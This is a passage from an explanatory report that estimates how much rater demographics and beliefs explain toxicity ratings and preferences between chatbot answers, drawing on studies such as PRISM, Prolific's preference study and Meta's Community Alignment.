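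A comparison within one dataset avoids this problem. Hu and Collier fitted the regression with all the attributes, then removed them one at a time and recorded how far R² fell. In the Kumar dataset, the drop was 0.024 for race, 0.019 for whether the rater was LGBTQ, 0.018 for political affiliation, and 0.013 for the rater's opinion of whether toxic posts are a problem. It was only 0.004 each for age and gender. Attitudes mattered in this dataset, but no single attitude mattered as much as race.

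These figures are rough. For the politeness ratings, removing age reduced the explained variance by 0.019, which is more than the 0.014 that all the attributes together explain in the full dataset. That would be impossible if both numbers came from the same ratings, so the figures for removing single attributes presumably come from the samples of 600 ratings per dataset that Hu and Collier drew for a separate experiment. In that experiment, they told language models each rater's attributes and saw only modest gains in accuracy.

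Small samples also inflate R², because a regression with many attributes and few ratings fits some of the noise. With 600 ratings, 40 meaningless yes-or-no attributes would explain about 7% of the variance by chance. In the sample from the Kumar dataset, the attributes appeared to explain 20% of the variance, but the full dataset of about half a million ratings gives a more reliable figure of 10.6%.

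### Racist beliefs and the rating of racist posts

Sap and colleagues studied attitudes much more closely. They had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts. Five were hostile to Black people, five contained swearwords but no slurs, and five were in African American English, a dialect that toxicity detectors often flag by mistake. The researchers then asked the raters about seven attitudes. To measure racist beliefs, for instance, they asked how much the raters agreed that discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem in the United States.

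The table shows how strongly each characteristic was associated with a person's average offensiveness rating for the five anti-Black posts. Sap and colleagues reported correlations (r) for beliefs and politics, but gaps in standard deviations (d) for gender and race. To make these easier to compare, the last column converts both to explained variance by squaring each correlation and applying the earlier formula for groups of unequal size to each gap.

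| Rater characteristic | Association | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 | 20% |
| Support for free offensive speech | r = −0.39 | 16% |
| Altruism | r = 0.38 | 14% |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 | 14% |
| Empathy | r = 0.29 | 8% |
| Gender (women rated higher) | d = 0.32 | 2.5% |
| Race (Black raters rated higher) | d = 0.30 | 1% |

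Racist beliefs explain about ten times as much of the variation in ratings as gender does, and about 25 times as much as race. Race explains so little partly because only 13% of the raters were Black, and partly because the gap between Black and white raters was small. On the five-point scale, Black raters gave the anti-Black posts 3.85 on average and white raters 3.59. The percentages overlap and should not be added, because people who scored high on racist beliefs tended to doubt that hate speech does harm (r = −0.71).

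The percentages are also larger than they would be for single ratings, because averaging over five posts removes much of the random variation and much of each rater's reaction to particular posts. Suppose that two ratings by the same person correlate at 0.4 after adjusting for differences between posts. The variance of a five-post average is then 0.4 + 0.6/5, or 0.52 of the variance of a single rating, so the 26% explained by racist beliefs would fall to about 14% for single ratings. The percentages for gender and race would fall in the same proportion, so beliefs would still explain more than either, but the figures in this table can't be compared directly with Hu and Collier's.

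Hu and Collier's 4.5% for the same paper comes from a second study, in which 173 people rated about 600 posts, with roughly six raters per post. That figure may not include raters' beliefs, because Hu and Collier say they left out some available attributes and list only race, gender and political leaning for this dataset. Sap and colleagues measured beliefs in the second study with one question for each attitude, and people with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist.

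Beliefs about race unsurprisingly predict ratings of posts about race. One of the anti-Black posts complains that there is no white history month, and a rater who says minorities already get more respect than they deserve has largely given their opinion of that post. The same overlap makes political ideology a good predictor on political subjects, but it is stronger here because the scale and the posts are both about race.

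A developer also can't work out these beliefs from a sign-up form. In the first study, race explained under 4% of the variance in racist beliefs and gender under 2%. Political leaning explained about half, but a person has to disclose it.

### Predicting a vote

Hu and Collier contrast the ratings with the 2012 presidential vote, which personal attributes predict very well. Their regression on 2,728 respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, had an R² of 0.72. They suggest that political polarization has made votes easier to predict, while the hatefulness of a tweet leaves more room for interpretation.

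R² would be higher for votes than for ratings even if the attributes mattered equally in both, which explains part of the difference. Every respondent answered the same question about their vote, so none of the variance in votes comes from differences between texts. Most voters have also settled on a candidate by election day and would give the same answer if asked again, while a rating of an unfamiliar tweet depends a good deal on chance.

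The larger reason is that the regression included attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, so the 0.72 doesn't show that you can tell how someone voted from their age, race or gender. Statistical models that use only age, gender, race, education and income, fitted to the same series of surveys from 1952 to 2020, pick the right party for about 64% of voters whose data weren't used to fit them. Adding attributes such as religion, marital status, region and home ownership raises this to 67%. With party identification added to the five basic attributes, accuracy has generally been at least 90% since the mid-1990s.

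These accuracies imply a range for R² if the two parties are equally strong and the predicted probabilities are right. If every voter is 64% likely to vote as predicted, R² is (0.64 − 0.36)², or 8%. If 28% of voters are certain to vote as predicted and the rest are coin flips, accuracy is also 64%, but R² is 28%. Demographics alone therefore explain between 8% and 28% of the variance in votes. For 90% accuracy, the range is 64% to 80%, and Hu and Collier's 72% is in the middle. Asking people about their politics could account for nearly all of the gap between their figure and one based on demographics alone.

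More recent work on American elections reaches similar conclusions. Swatton (2025) titled a preprint *Predictive Modelling Shows Demographics Do Not Predict Vote Choice at the Individual Level*, though the figures above support a milder claim, since 64% is better than a coin flip. *Polarized About Not By Race and Gender* (2025) reports that racial and gender gaps in voting have changed little in recent decades, while Americans' opinions about race and gender have moved further apart. Sap and colleagues' raters fit this description well, since their ratings of racist posts were strongly related to their opinions about race and only weakly related to their own race.

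Group averages can also go out of date. Calvo, Pons and Shapiro (2025), in *Pitfalls of Demographic Forecasts of US Elections*, tested forecasts that assume each group will keep voting as it does now. Even with perfect knowledge of the future electorate's demographics, these forecasts did worse than guessing that every election would end 50–50. One reason is that groups' preferences shifted between elections. They also found that models fitted to counties imply much stronger links between demographics and voting than models fitted to individuals, which they suggest may be due to the ecological fallacy. The county models forecast large swings that never happened.

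### What the regression leaves out

Hu and Collier's equation has no group-by-item interaction, so a group's opposite reactions to different texts partly cancel and make the attribute look unimportant. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, conservative raters gave the anti-Black posts lower offensiveness ratings than liberals did (r = −0.37) but gave the posts with swearwords higher ones (r = 0.17). Holding traditional values also predicted lower ratings for the anti-Black posts, and it was the best predictor of high ratings for swearing (r = 0.25). Hu and Collier's regression on the second study pools different kinds of post, and removing political leaning from it lowered R² by only 0.005, probably in part because such opposite reactions cancelled.

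The POPQUORN ratings show the same problem with age and gender. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) reports significant differences by gender, age and education in 1,000 offensiveness ratings from the dataset. Men rated the Reddit comments as more offensive than women did, 1.77 against 1.58 out of 5, whereas women gave the higher ratings to anti-Black posts in Sap and colleagues' study. For a comment that called women's studies dumb, raters under 30 gave a 5 and most of those aged 50 and over gave a 1. One rater in the older group also gave a 5, so age did not predict every rating even on a comment that divided the age groups this sharply.

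Mehrotra and colleagues report how strong the evidence for these differences is, but not how much variance they explain. Dividing their chi-squared value for gender (13.3) by the 1,000 ratings shows that gender explains at most about 1.3% of the variance in these ratings, although the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0099).

The equation also adds up the separate effects of the attributes, so it misses effects that depend on their combination. If young women and old men both rated a post as offensive while young men and old women did not, age and gender would each show no effect. When an attribute such as age is entered as a number, the equation fits a straight line, so it misses a pattern in which the middle-aged differ from both the young and the old.

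Evidence from voting suggests that this second kind of omission may be small. Random forests can detect combinations of attributes and nonlinear effects, yet they predict votes from the five basic demographics no better than ordinary logistic regression does (63.9% against 64.5%). Calvo and colleagues found that more flexible models tend to capture more of the variation in individual votes but did not forecast later elections any better. This evidence isn't conclusive for texts, however, because everyone in an election answers the same question, so votes can't be used to test whether a group's reaction changes from one text to the next.

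### Judging a text and choosing an answer

Hu and Collier measured group effects, which cancel when a person chooses between two answers, but left out the group-by-item interaction, which remains. Their marginal R² values of 0.5% to 10.6% are therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on how well demographics predict preferences between chatbot answers. Demographic groups could have the same preferences in a dataset where the marginal R² is 10%, and very different preferences in one where it is zero.

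People rating a post's offensiveness also answer a different question from people judging a chatbot's reply. To measure offensiveness, Sap and colleagues asked raters how offensive a post seemed to them and how offensive it could seem to anyone, then averaged the two answers, which were highly correlated. Half of the score is a guess about other people's reactions, and raters who disagree about their own reactions may well agree on that guess. Someone who asks a chatbot about her own loss doesn't have to consider how a stranger would react to the reply. She judges it by whether it helps her, which depends on what she wanted when she asked.

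The texts also differ from AI replies. Many posts in these datasets were included because someone expected them to offend, and Sap and colleagues chose their anti-Black posts for that reason. Raters' racist beliefs can explain much of the variation in how they judge such posts, but would explain little of the choice between two polite replies about grief. Other attitudes might matter more there. For example, whether someone wants religious content from an AI could well predict which reply they prefer, but none of the ten datasets recorded this.

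## Age, gender, ethnicity, religion and politics as predictors of which chatbot answer people prefer

Two large datasets record how people of known background judged chatbot answers. The papers that introduced them show that demographic groups ask chatbots about different things and rank the chatbots somewhat differently, but neither paper measures how well a person's group predicts which answer that person will prefer. A rough calculation from the statistical model published in one of them suggests that, when the choice between two chatbots is close, a person's age typically changes the probability of preferring one over the other by about three percentage points.

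The older dataset is PRISM. Kirk and colleagues recruited its 1,500 participants in November and December 2023 through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in research. Two samples matched the British and American censuses by age, ethnicity and gender, and the rest came from studies in 33 other countries. All of them spoke English, and the sample as a whole leans white, Western and educated.

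Participants completed a survey about their background, and the researchers then asked each of them to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. The opening answers came from a pool of 21 models, which the researchers told to write no more than 50 words so that length would not sway the scores. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation.

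Four of the six conversations in PRISM steer people toward subjects they are likely to disagree on, so group differences are more likely to show up there than in ordinary chats. But participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely scored the same answer. If Ana asks about grief and Beatriz asks about football, a gap between their scores could come from differences between the two women, the questions, or the models' knowledge of football.

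### What different groups ask about

Because of this problem, Kirk and colleagues first checked whether groups ask about different things. They used software to sort 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics by similarity of meaning, leaving the rest unsorted. For each topic, they fitted a regression estimating how the probability of raising it varies with gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion, adjusting for conversation type.

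Of the coefficients for these attributes, 11% were significant at the 99% level. About 1% would be significant by chance if identity and topic were unrelated, so the two have some connection. Women and non-binary people asked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and Black participants asked less about climate change than white participants did.

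The number of significant coefficients does not show how large the differences are. An average topic accounts for about 3% of the prompts. Suppose women raise such a topic twice as often as men, in 4.3% of their prompts compared with 2.1%. By the formula for choices given earlier, gender then explains about 0.4% of the variance in whether a prompt is about that topic, and the best guess about any woman's next prompt is still that it will be about something else.

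The researchers also looked at small clusters of nearly identical prompts. In 84% of these, the people who wrote the prompts were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw of participants. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists, and they differed in which answers they preferred.

So differences in topic cannot account for all the disagreement, but the cluster is too small to show whether religion accounts for the rest. With seven religious and seven irreligious people, the gap between the shares of each group who prefer a given kind of answer can have a standard error of 27 points. The gap would have to exceed 50 points before a researcher could rule out chance.

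### Rankings and the luck of the draw

Kirk and colleagues then ranked the 21 models by preference. They converted each person's scores into wins, losses and ties between models, and used these to define a random walk that tends to move from each model to one that beats it. A model's score is the share of time the walk spends on it.

The models' ranking depended on who was asked and what they were talking about. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while the opposite was true of Anthropic's Claude 2.

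Which model ranked first also depended heavily on chance. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models had fairly even scores, so a different draw could put a different model first. Rankings will therefore differ between groups of 100 people even if the members of each group have nothing in common. A ranking by 100 women or 100 Catholics is evidence about women or Catholics only if it differs from the overall ranking by more than a random 100 people's ranking would.

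The one figure for explained variance in the main text of Kirk and colleagues' paper, an R² of 0.06, is the share of variation in scores that comes from features of the answers, such as their length and whether they contain a numbered list, end with a question, refuse the request or include a disclaimer that the model is only an AI. It does not measure the effect of demographics. They left it to future work to separate the contributions of the participant, the model and the conversation.

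### A model with a term for each group

Researchers at Prolific wrote *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. Prolific sells access to participants, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that developers should test their models on demographically varied people. It has released the data, so others can check the analysis.

The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States and compared 28 models from 2025, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Each participant chose a subject and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked the better model or declared a tie, first on four specific qualities and then overall.

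To turn these choices into rankings, the researchers used a hierarchical Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula with adjustments for demographic groups and Davidson's allowance for ties. "Hierarchical" refers to how the model estimates the group adjustments.

1. Each chatbot has a baseline skill, θ, which is the same for all raters.
2. Each chatbot also has an adjustment, u, for every age group, ethnic group and political affiliation. If people over 55 like a chatbot more than other people do, its adjustment for that age group is positive.
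3. For a particular rater, the model adds up the three adjustments that apply and divides the sum by √3, which keeps the combined effect of three attributes on the same scale as the effect of one.
4. The advantage of chatbot A over chatbot B for that rater is the gap in skill plus the gap in adjustments:

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

5. The advantage determines the probability of each outcome. The constant ν sets how common ties are:

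P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

Suppose that A's skill exceeds B's by 0.10 and that 10% of evenly matched comparisons end in ties, which makes ν about 0.22. For a rater whose groups don't lean either way, A wins 50% of the time and B wins 41%. For a rater whose three adjustments favour B by 0.30 in total, η is 0.10 − 0.17, or −0.07, so A wins 42% of the time and B wins 48%. B is now the more likely choice, but predicting B for her would still be wrong 52% of the time.

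The model estimates the groups' adjustments from the data, along with a number for each attribute, τ, that sets how widely those adjustments can spread. If the age groups make nearly the same choices, τ for age shrinks toward zero, and so do all the age adjustments. This keeps a small group's odd results from having too much influence.

Preferences differed most by age. The average difference between a chatbot's rank within a group and its rank overall was 2.8 places by age, 1.5 by political affiliation and 1.3 by ethnicity. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans under 35 and second among Britons under 35. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, also ranked first among older people in both countries.

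### How far a group moves one choice

The value of τ for age would show how much a rater's age matters to a single choice, but the paper does not report the fitted values. It gives only the prior, the distribution the researchers considered plausible before seeing any data, which is exponential with a mean of 1/12 (about 0.083).

If τ equaled that mean, a typical age adjustment would change η by about 0.07 (√2 × 0.083 / √3). Ignoring ties, this would shift an even choice between two chatbots to 53% against 47%. Age, ethnicity and politics together would typically shift it to 56% against 44%. Age would explain about 0.5% of the variation in such choices, and all three attributes together about 1.4%.

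The real τ for age may well be larger, because age mattered more than the other two attributes. If τ were three times the assumed mean, a typical age adjustment would turn an even choice into 60 against 40, and age would explain 4%. The researchers' starting assumption gave only a 5% chance to a value at least that large, though thousands of comparisons could easily have outweighed it. Anyone can replace these estimates by fitting the model to the released data.

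### Why 2.8 places is a small difference

A shift of 2.8 places may describe the same difference as a shift of three percentage points, though it sounds larger. If two rankings of n chatbots are unrelated, a chatbot's place differs between them by an average of (n² − 1) / 3n, which is 9.3 places for 28 chatbots. The age groups' rankings are much closer to the overall ranking than that.

The chatbots' win rates are also close together. If the best of the 28 chatbots won 65% of its comparisons, the worst won 35%, and the rest were evenly spaced between them, neighbours would be 1.1 percentage points apart, and a 3-point change in a chatbot's win rate would move it nearly three places. In practice, some are even closer. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* describes many of the lower-ranked chatbots as statistically indistinguishable, so very small changes in win rate can reorder them.

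Some of the movement is also noise. Each demographic group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. If these were spread evenly, each chatbot would appear in about 130 to 190 comparisons per group, and its share of wins would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. On the invented scale above, that is enough to move a chatbot three or four places by chance. The hierarchical model removes part of this noise by pulling the groups' estimates together, but the paper does not report how far ranks would move if the groups had identical tastes.

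The difference between age and the other attributes is probably still real. Noise affects all three, and it should affect political affiliation more than age, because the British participants are divided among five parties but only three age bands. Yet ranks differed nearly twice as much by age as by politics.

The model's most important limitation is that it has no term for the individual. It would give two participants with the same age band, ethnicity and party the same probabilities for every pair of chatbots, and it would count any lasting difference between their preferences as chance. So the model can compare age with ethnicity, but it can't compare either with the differences among people of the same age and ethnicity.

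Adding a term for each person would not have helped much, because participants made barely more than one comparison each on average, too few to separate taste from chance. The 119,890 judgments cover five questions per comparison, which gives about 24,000 comparisons. PRISM is better suited to estimating individual preferences, since its average participant rated 14 of the 21 models.

Rankings can also understate how much groups differ, because opposite reactions to particular answers can cancel out, as they can in Hu and Collier's regression. Two age groups could rank all 28 chatbots in the same order and still disagree about every reply on religion. Small differences in rank between groups are therefore good evidence that they agree about which chatbot is better overall, but weak evidence that they agree about any one answer.

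Older participants declared ties slightly more often, but expressing the difference as a relative change can exaggerate it. Participants aged 18–34 declared a tie in 9.7% of comparisons and those aged 55 and over in 12.5%, which the researchers describe as a 29% rise in indecisiveness. If the two age groups are treated as equal in size, age explains 0.2% of the variance in whether someone declares a tie.

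A similar caution applies to combinations of attributes, since the model only adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics. The researchers tested this on tie rates and found that combinations accounted for 7% to 50% of the variance among group averages, depending on the country and the pair of attributes. In the United States, no combination departed from the simple sum by more than 2 percentage points. The largest British departure was 8.5 points, for a combination of ethnicity and party, and some of those British groups had as few as 26 observations.

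### Does age change people's tastes or their questions?

Participants in both datasets chose their own topics, so a difference between age groups may reflect what they asked about. In a hypothetical example from Kirk and colleagues, men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 has little information about them, so GPT-4 ranks lower among men even if men and women like the same answers. The Prolific model has no term for topic, so it can't separate differences in taste from differences in topic.

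Age is associated with how people use chatbots. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and asked the roughly 1,300 who used chatbots at least weekly what they used them for. Older users were less likely to report each of the five uses surveyed: practical tasks, planning, emotional support, deep conversation and role-play. The odds of reporting each use were 16% to 26% lower for each additional decade of age.

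The steepest decline with age was for emotional support, where the odds fell 26% per decade, which reduces them to 30% of their starting value over 40 years. If 40% of 25-year-old regular users turn to a chatbot for support, about 17% of 65-year-olds do. Despite this large gap, the best guess for an individual of either age is still that they do not.

Enock and Margetts included age, gender, education and political orientation in the same regressions, which had a pseudo-R² of only 0.01 to 0.04. (Pseudo-R² is a counterpart of R² for yes-or-no outcomes, and is usually lower.) So age predicts every type of use, but only weakly, leaving most of the variation among users unexplained. Like Pew's figures on age, the survey doesn't show which of two answers a person would choose.

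If older people prefer Gemini because they ask more often about subjects that Gemini handles well, a developer doesn't need to know anyone's age, because the subject is visible in the prompt. Knowing users' ages would help only if older and younger people who ask the same question want different answers. Testing that requires many people of each age to judge the same answers, which neither dataset provides at scale.

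### What people say they want

Before their conversations, PRISM participants also imagined instructing an AI how to behave and wrote a few sentences on what it should and should not do. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read all 1,500 responses and coded the values each one mentioned, such as truthfulness, politeness or creativity.

Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Warmth and support, usefulness, politeness, and protection from harm were each requested by 21% to 23% of respondents. The coding involved a good deal of judgment. A second person independently coded a tenth of the responses, and the two coders' agreement was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the variation in these codes therefore comes from the coder, and respondents' attributes cannot explain that part.

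The researchers then ran regressions to predict 13 of the values from age, gender, employment, education, marital status, command of English, cultural region, and familiarity with and use of AI. Gender, education and region were the most consistent predictors. Age, which mattered most in the Prolific study, was only occasionally predictive.

The clearest gender result is that men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask for warmth and support. They were also 5.6 points less likely to ask for politeness and 4.1 points less likely to ask for creativity. People with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness and 12 points more likely to ask for careful, critical reasoning. They were 9 points less likely to ask for warmth.

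The paper gives no R², but its coefficients allow an estimate. If respondents are half men and half women, and 23% of them ask for warmth, then about 29% of women and 17% of men do, and gender explains 2.2% of the variance. The best guess for a man or a woman is still that they will not ask for warmth. Truthfulness is a rare case in which a demographic label could change the best guess, because close to half of all respondents ask for it. If a fifth of respondents have a graduate degree, about 57% of them ask for truthfulness, compared with 47% of everyone else. Guessing "yes" for people with graduate degrees and "no" for others would be right 54% of the time, compared with 51% for guessing "no" for everyone.

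Even these small effects may be overstated. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had no prior hypotheses, so they first used LASSO, which discards predictors that contribute little, and then tested the remaining predictors on the same responses. Predictors that pass the first step partly by luck look more significant in the second than they should. The researchers call the regressions exploratory and present the results as hypotheses for others to test.

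What people say they want from an AI is also a poor guide to which answers they choose. Someone who does not mention politeness may take it for granted, so a difference between what men and women ask for may reflect only what comes to mind. In the PRISM survey, participants rated how important it was that an AI be factual, creative, safe and so on. After each conversation, they rated how much the same qualities had influenced their choice of model. The two sets of ratings were weakly correlated, which Kirk and colleagues suggest may partly reflect the conversations, the models or the design of the task.

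About 15% of respondents mentioned how human a chatbot should seem. Of these, 57% wanted it to seem human, 33% did not, and the rest were undecided. Neither age nor gender significantly predicted which side they took. But this group had only about 230 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The estimate for men ranges from 20 points less likely than women to want a humanlike chatbot to 11 points more likely.

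### Missing data on religion and politics

The four studies test different attributes, and the gaps are largest for religion and politics.

| Attribute | Topics people raise (PRISM) | Ranking of chatbots (Prolific) | Wishes in people's own words (PRISM) | Types of use (UK survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Gender | Tested | Not tested | Tested | Tested |
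| Ethnicity | Tested | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Religion | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Politics | Not tested | Tested | Not tested | Tested |

Only the second column concerns a preference between chatbots. It doesn't include gender or religion, so it shows how important age appears relative to ethnicity and politics alone.

The most common subjects in the Prolific conversations were health, sports, technology, cooking and the creative arts, which give Republicans and Democrats little to disagree about. The average shift of 1.5 places therefore shows that party affiliation has a modest effect on which chatbot people like for everyday purposes, but not necessarily on which answer they prefer about immigration. When Sap and colleagues asked Americans to rate racist posts, political leaning predicted their ratings much better than race or gender did.

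Some evidence suggests that the same would hold for chatbots. In PRISM, 18% of respondents wrote that an AI should not take sides or try to influence them, and many asked for neutrality. But some objected to a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others to a "woke/liberal" one. People who want neutrality may therefore disagree about which answer is neutral, and ideology is the obvious candidate for predicting which one they choose. PRISM did not record ideology, so its data can't be used to test this. In the British survey, political orientation significantly predicted only one of the five uses, role-play, and the effect was very small.

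For religion, the only evidence on preferences comes from the 14 people who asked whether God exists. Few of the 1,500 respondents volunteered a wish for religious content. The coders counted five requests for an AI that follows tradition and one for an AI that nurtures spiritual belief, and one participant wanted answers in line with their religious views. People who would welcome religious content aren't necessarily rare, though. Religion and spirituality was one of the topics participants raised more often when asked to talk about something important to them, and a person may be glad of a religious reply while grieving without thinking to request one in a survey.

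PRISM has the data for a larger test, because it records each participant's religion and scores for every answer. A researcher could use the conversations about religion, death and family to compare how much of the variation in scores lies between religious and irreligious participants with how much lies within each group. Neither Kirk and colleagues' main analysis nor the regressions on people's wishes make that comparison.

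## Nationality and culture as predictors

Developers often know a user's country before anything else about them, and researchers have long used country as a stand-in for culture. Most of the variation in values is among people of the same country, although countries do differ, in some respects more than age groups or genders do. The one cross-country survey of choices between chatbot answers suggests that those choices also vary mostly within countries.

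### What people in five countries chose

Zhang and colleagues' project at Meta produced two datasets. The 15,000 people mentioned earlier took part in a survey by the polling company YouGov, which recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to match the national population by age, gender, education and region. Community Alignment, the dataset the project is named after, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. The survey is better evidence about countries because its samples are representative.

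For the survey, Zhang and colleagues wanted answers that differed in the values they expressed. They settled on four dimensions:

- traditional against secular-rational values, meaning religion, family and authority against reason and openness to social change
- survival against self-expression values, meaning economic and physical security against autonomy, tolerance and political participation
- individualism against collectivism
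- traditional against progressive views of gender roles

The first two come from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who found that these two account for much of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. A pilot study with about 200 people per country suggested that both also mattered most for chatbot answers, so the researchers used them for 70% of the prompts.

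The 60 prompts were all everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom" or "Who were the Normans?" Meta's model Llama 3.3 wrote a default answer to each, along with several answers reflecting different positions on one dimension. The researchers picked one of these for each end of the dimension and one that was balanced. Professional translators put everything into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose one of the four answers to each.

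The researchers scored each choice 0 for a traditional (or survival) answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 1 for a secular-rational (or self-expression) one, then averaged each person's scores. The averages were distributed similarly in all five countries, with most people near the middle and a substantial number in every corner of the chart. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two dimensions do not explain variation across countries for these prompts, though people within each country vary a lot.

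This is surprising because Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions should favour nationality as a predictor if any do. The researchers suspect the prompts explain it. World Values Survey respondents say how important God is in their lives and whether abortion is justifiable, while these participants were choosing travel tips and wedding toasts.

### The share that lies between countries

The conclusion depends partly on the researchers' decision to exclude every case in which a participant picked the default answer. They did this because the default usually leaned toward secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave those values two answers out of four. But the countries differ most clearly in how often participants chose the default. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%.

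Based on these five percentages, nationality explains 3% of the variance in whether someone picks the default. The average is 49%, so the total variance is 0.49 × 0.51, or 0.25. The variance between countries, which is their average squared distance from 49%, is 0.0075. Knowing someone's country would raise the share of correct guesses about whether they pick the default from 51% to 57%. For the two most distant countries alone, the United States and India, nationality explains nearly 7% of the variance.

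The 3% applies to one kind of choice and does not show why the countries differ. Indians may like the default less because of its values, or because a model wrote it in English and it reads worse in translation. The 3% is also a share of all the variance, including chance and differences between prompts, so nationality would explain a larger share of the variance between people.

The finding of wide variation within countries also needs a correction for chance. About 14 of the 20 prompts each participant saw concerned the two main dimensions. After the researchers dropped the default answer, the typical American had five or six choices left, or about three per dimension. If all Americans had picked at random among the three remaining answers, their averages would have had a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to put people in every corner of the chart. Real differences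 in taste probably account for some of the scatter, but the chart can't show how much.

Community Alignment is better suited to that question, because its median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, and at least 10 people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Its weakness is its sample, which came through a data-labelling platform. The researchers could balance only 2,215 of the annotators by age, gender and ethnicity, and they avoid calling even that subset representative.

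### Similar answers hide disagreement

How well nationality or any other attribute predicts a person's preferences depends on how much the answers they choose between differ. Zhang and colleagues gave the survey's prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values. The answers people compare are usually produced by having a single model write several to the same prompt. When a model wrote four, on average the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Increasing the models' randomness did not reliably broaden the range of values, since a model can vary its wording without varying the values it expresses.

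The measured effect of nationality depends on which replies people compare. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of people in one country and 40% in another, equally large, prefer a religious reply to a secular one. Nationality then explains 17% of the variance in choices between a religious and a secular reply. Suppose also that the two countries choose alike when both replies are secular, so nationality explains none of the variance in those choices. If 15% of the comparisons include a religious reply, nationality explains about 2.4% of the variance in all choices. If 60% do, it explains about 10%, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

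Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers at once and told it that they should "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

They then used PRISM's prompts to test whether the change matters for training. Instead of human raters, they used GPT-4o to choose whichever answer best expressed a given value, such as tradition, which simulates a rater with a consistent preference. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models on these choices and measured how often the fine-tuned model's answers expressed the value better than the original model's. When they trained on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, the rate was close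 to 50%, meaning no improvement. It rose to between 70% and 90% when they trained on varied answers from a single model.

Even a perfectly consistent preference for tradition is almost undetectable in data like PRISM's. A small difference between countries in that dataset, such as PaLM 2's lower rank among Americans, is therefore weak evidence that the countries' tastes are similar. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' own 86% of the time on tradition and 78% on survival, but it labelled every version of the data, so its errors can't easily explain the gap between versions.

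However, more varied answers do not by themselves make nationality a better predictor relative to others. They bring out disagreements within a country, such as the one between Ana and Beatriz, as well as between countries, and only data can show which increase more. In the YouGov survey, the researchers made the answers as distinct as they could, but preferences still looked similar across countries.

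### How far apart countries are in their values

The strongest recent evidence for nationality comes from the World Values Survey. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied how well language models imitate people from 59 countries. To justify grouping people by country, they first compared it with other groupings, using real people's answers to 160 questions, given between 2017 and 2022.

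Researchers sorted respondents into small groups by country and two other attributes, then compared pairs of groups that differed in only one attribute. For example, Brazilian women aged 25–44 and Mexican women of the same age differ only in country, while Brazilian women and Brazilian men aged 25–44 differ only in gender. For each pair, they averaged the distance between the two groups' answers across questions.

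Changing the country moved the answers most, with an average distance of 0.478, compared with 0.288 for education, 0.281 for income, 0.272 for age and 0.214 for gender. According to the effect sizes Jian and colleagues report, a random pair of groups from different countries was further apart than a random pair of different genders about 92% of the time, and further apart than a random pair with different levels of education about 82% of the time.

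Their measure of distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the whole distribution of answers and not just the average. Let H be the uncertainty about an answer, in bits:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the share of people giving each answer. The divergence between groups A and B is the uncertainty in the two groups combined, minus the average uncertainty within them:

divergence = H(A and B combined) − [H(A) + H(B)] / 2

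The measure is how much learning which of the two groups a person belongs to reduces uncertainty about their answer. It is 0 if the groups answer identically and 1 if they never give the same answer.

Even if people in two countries give very different distributions of answers to a question on a five-point scale, country may not predict an individual's answer well.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
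|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Country B | 30% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 30% |

The divergence between the two countries is 0.15, but both have an average answer of 3, so country explains none of the variance. Without knowing a person's country, there are 2.3 bits of uncertainty about their answer. Knowing it removes only 6% of that uncertainty and raises the accuracy of the best guess from 25% to 35%. The divergence is large because opinion in country B is split between the extremes, which makes people there harder to predict from their nationality.

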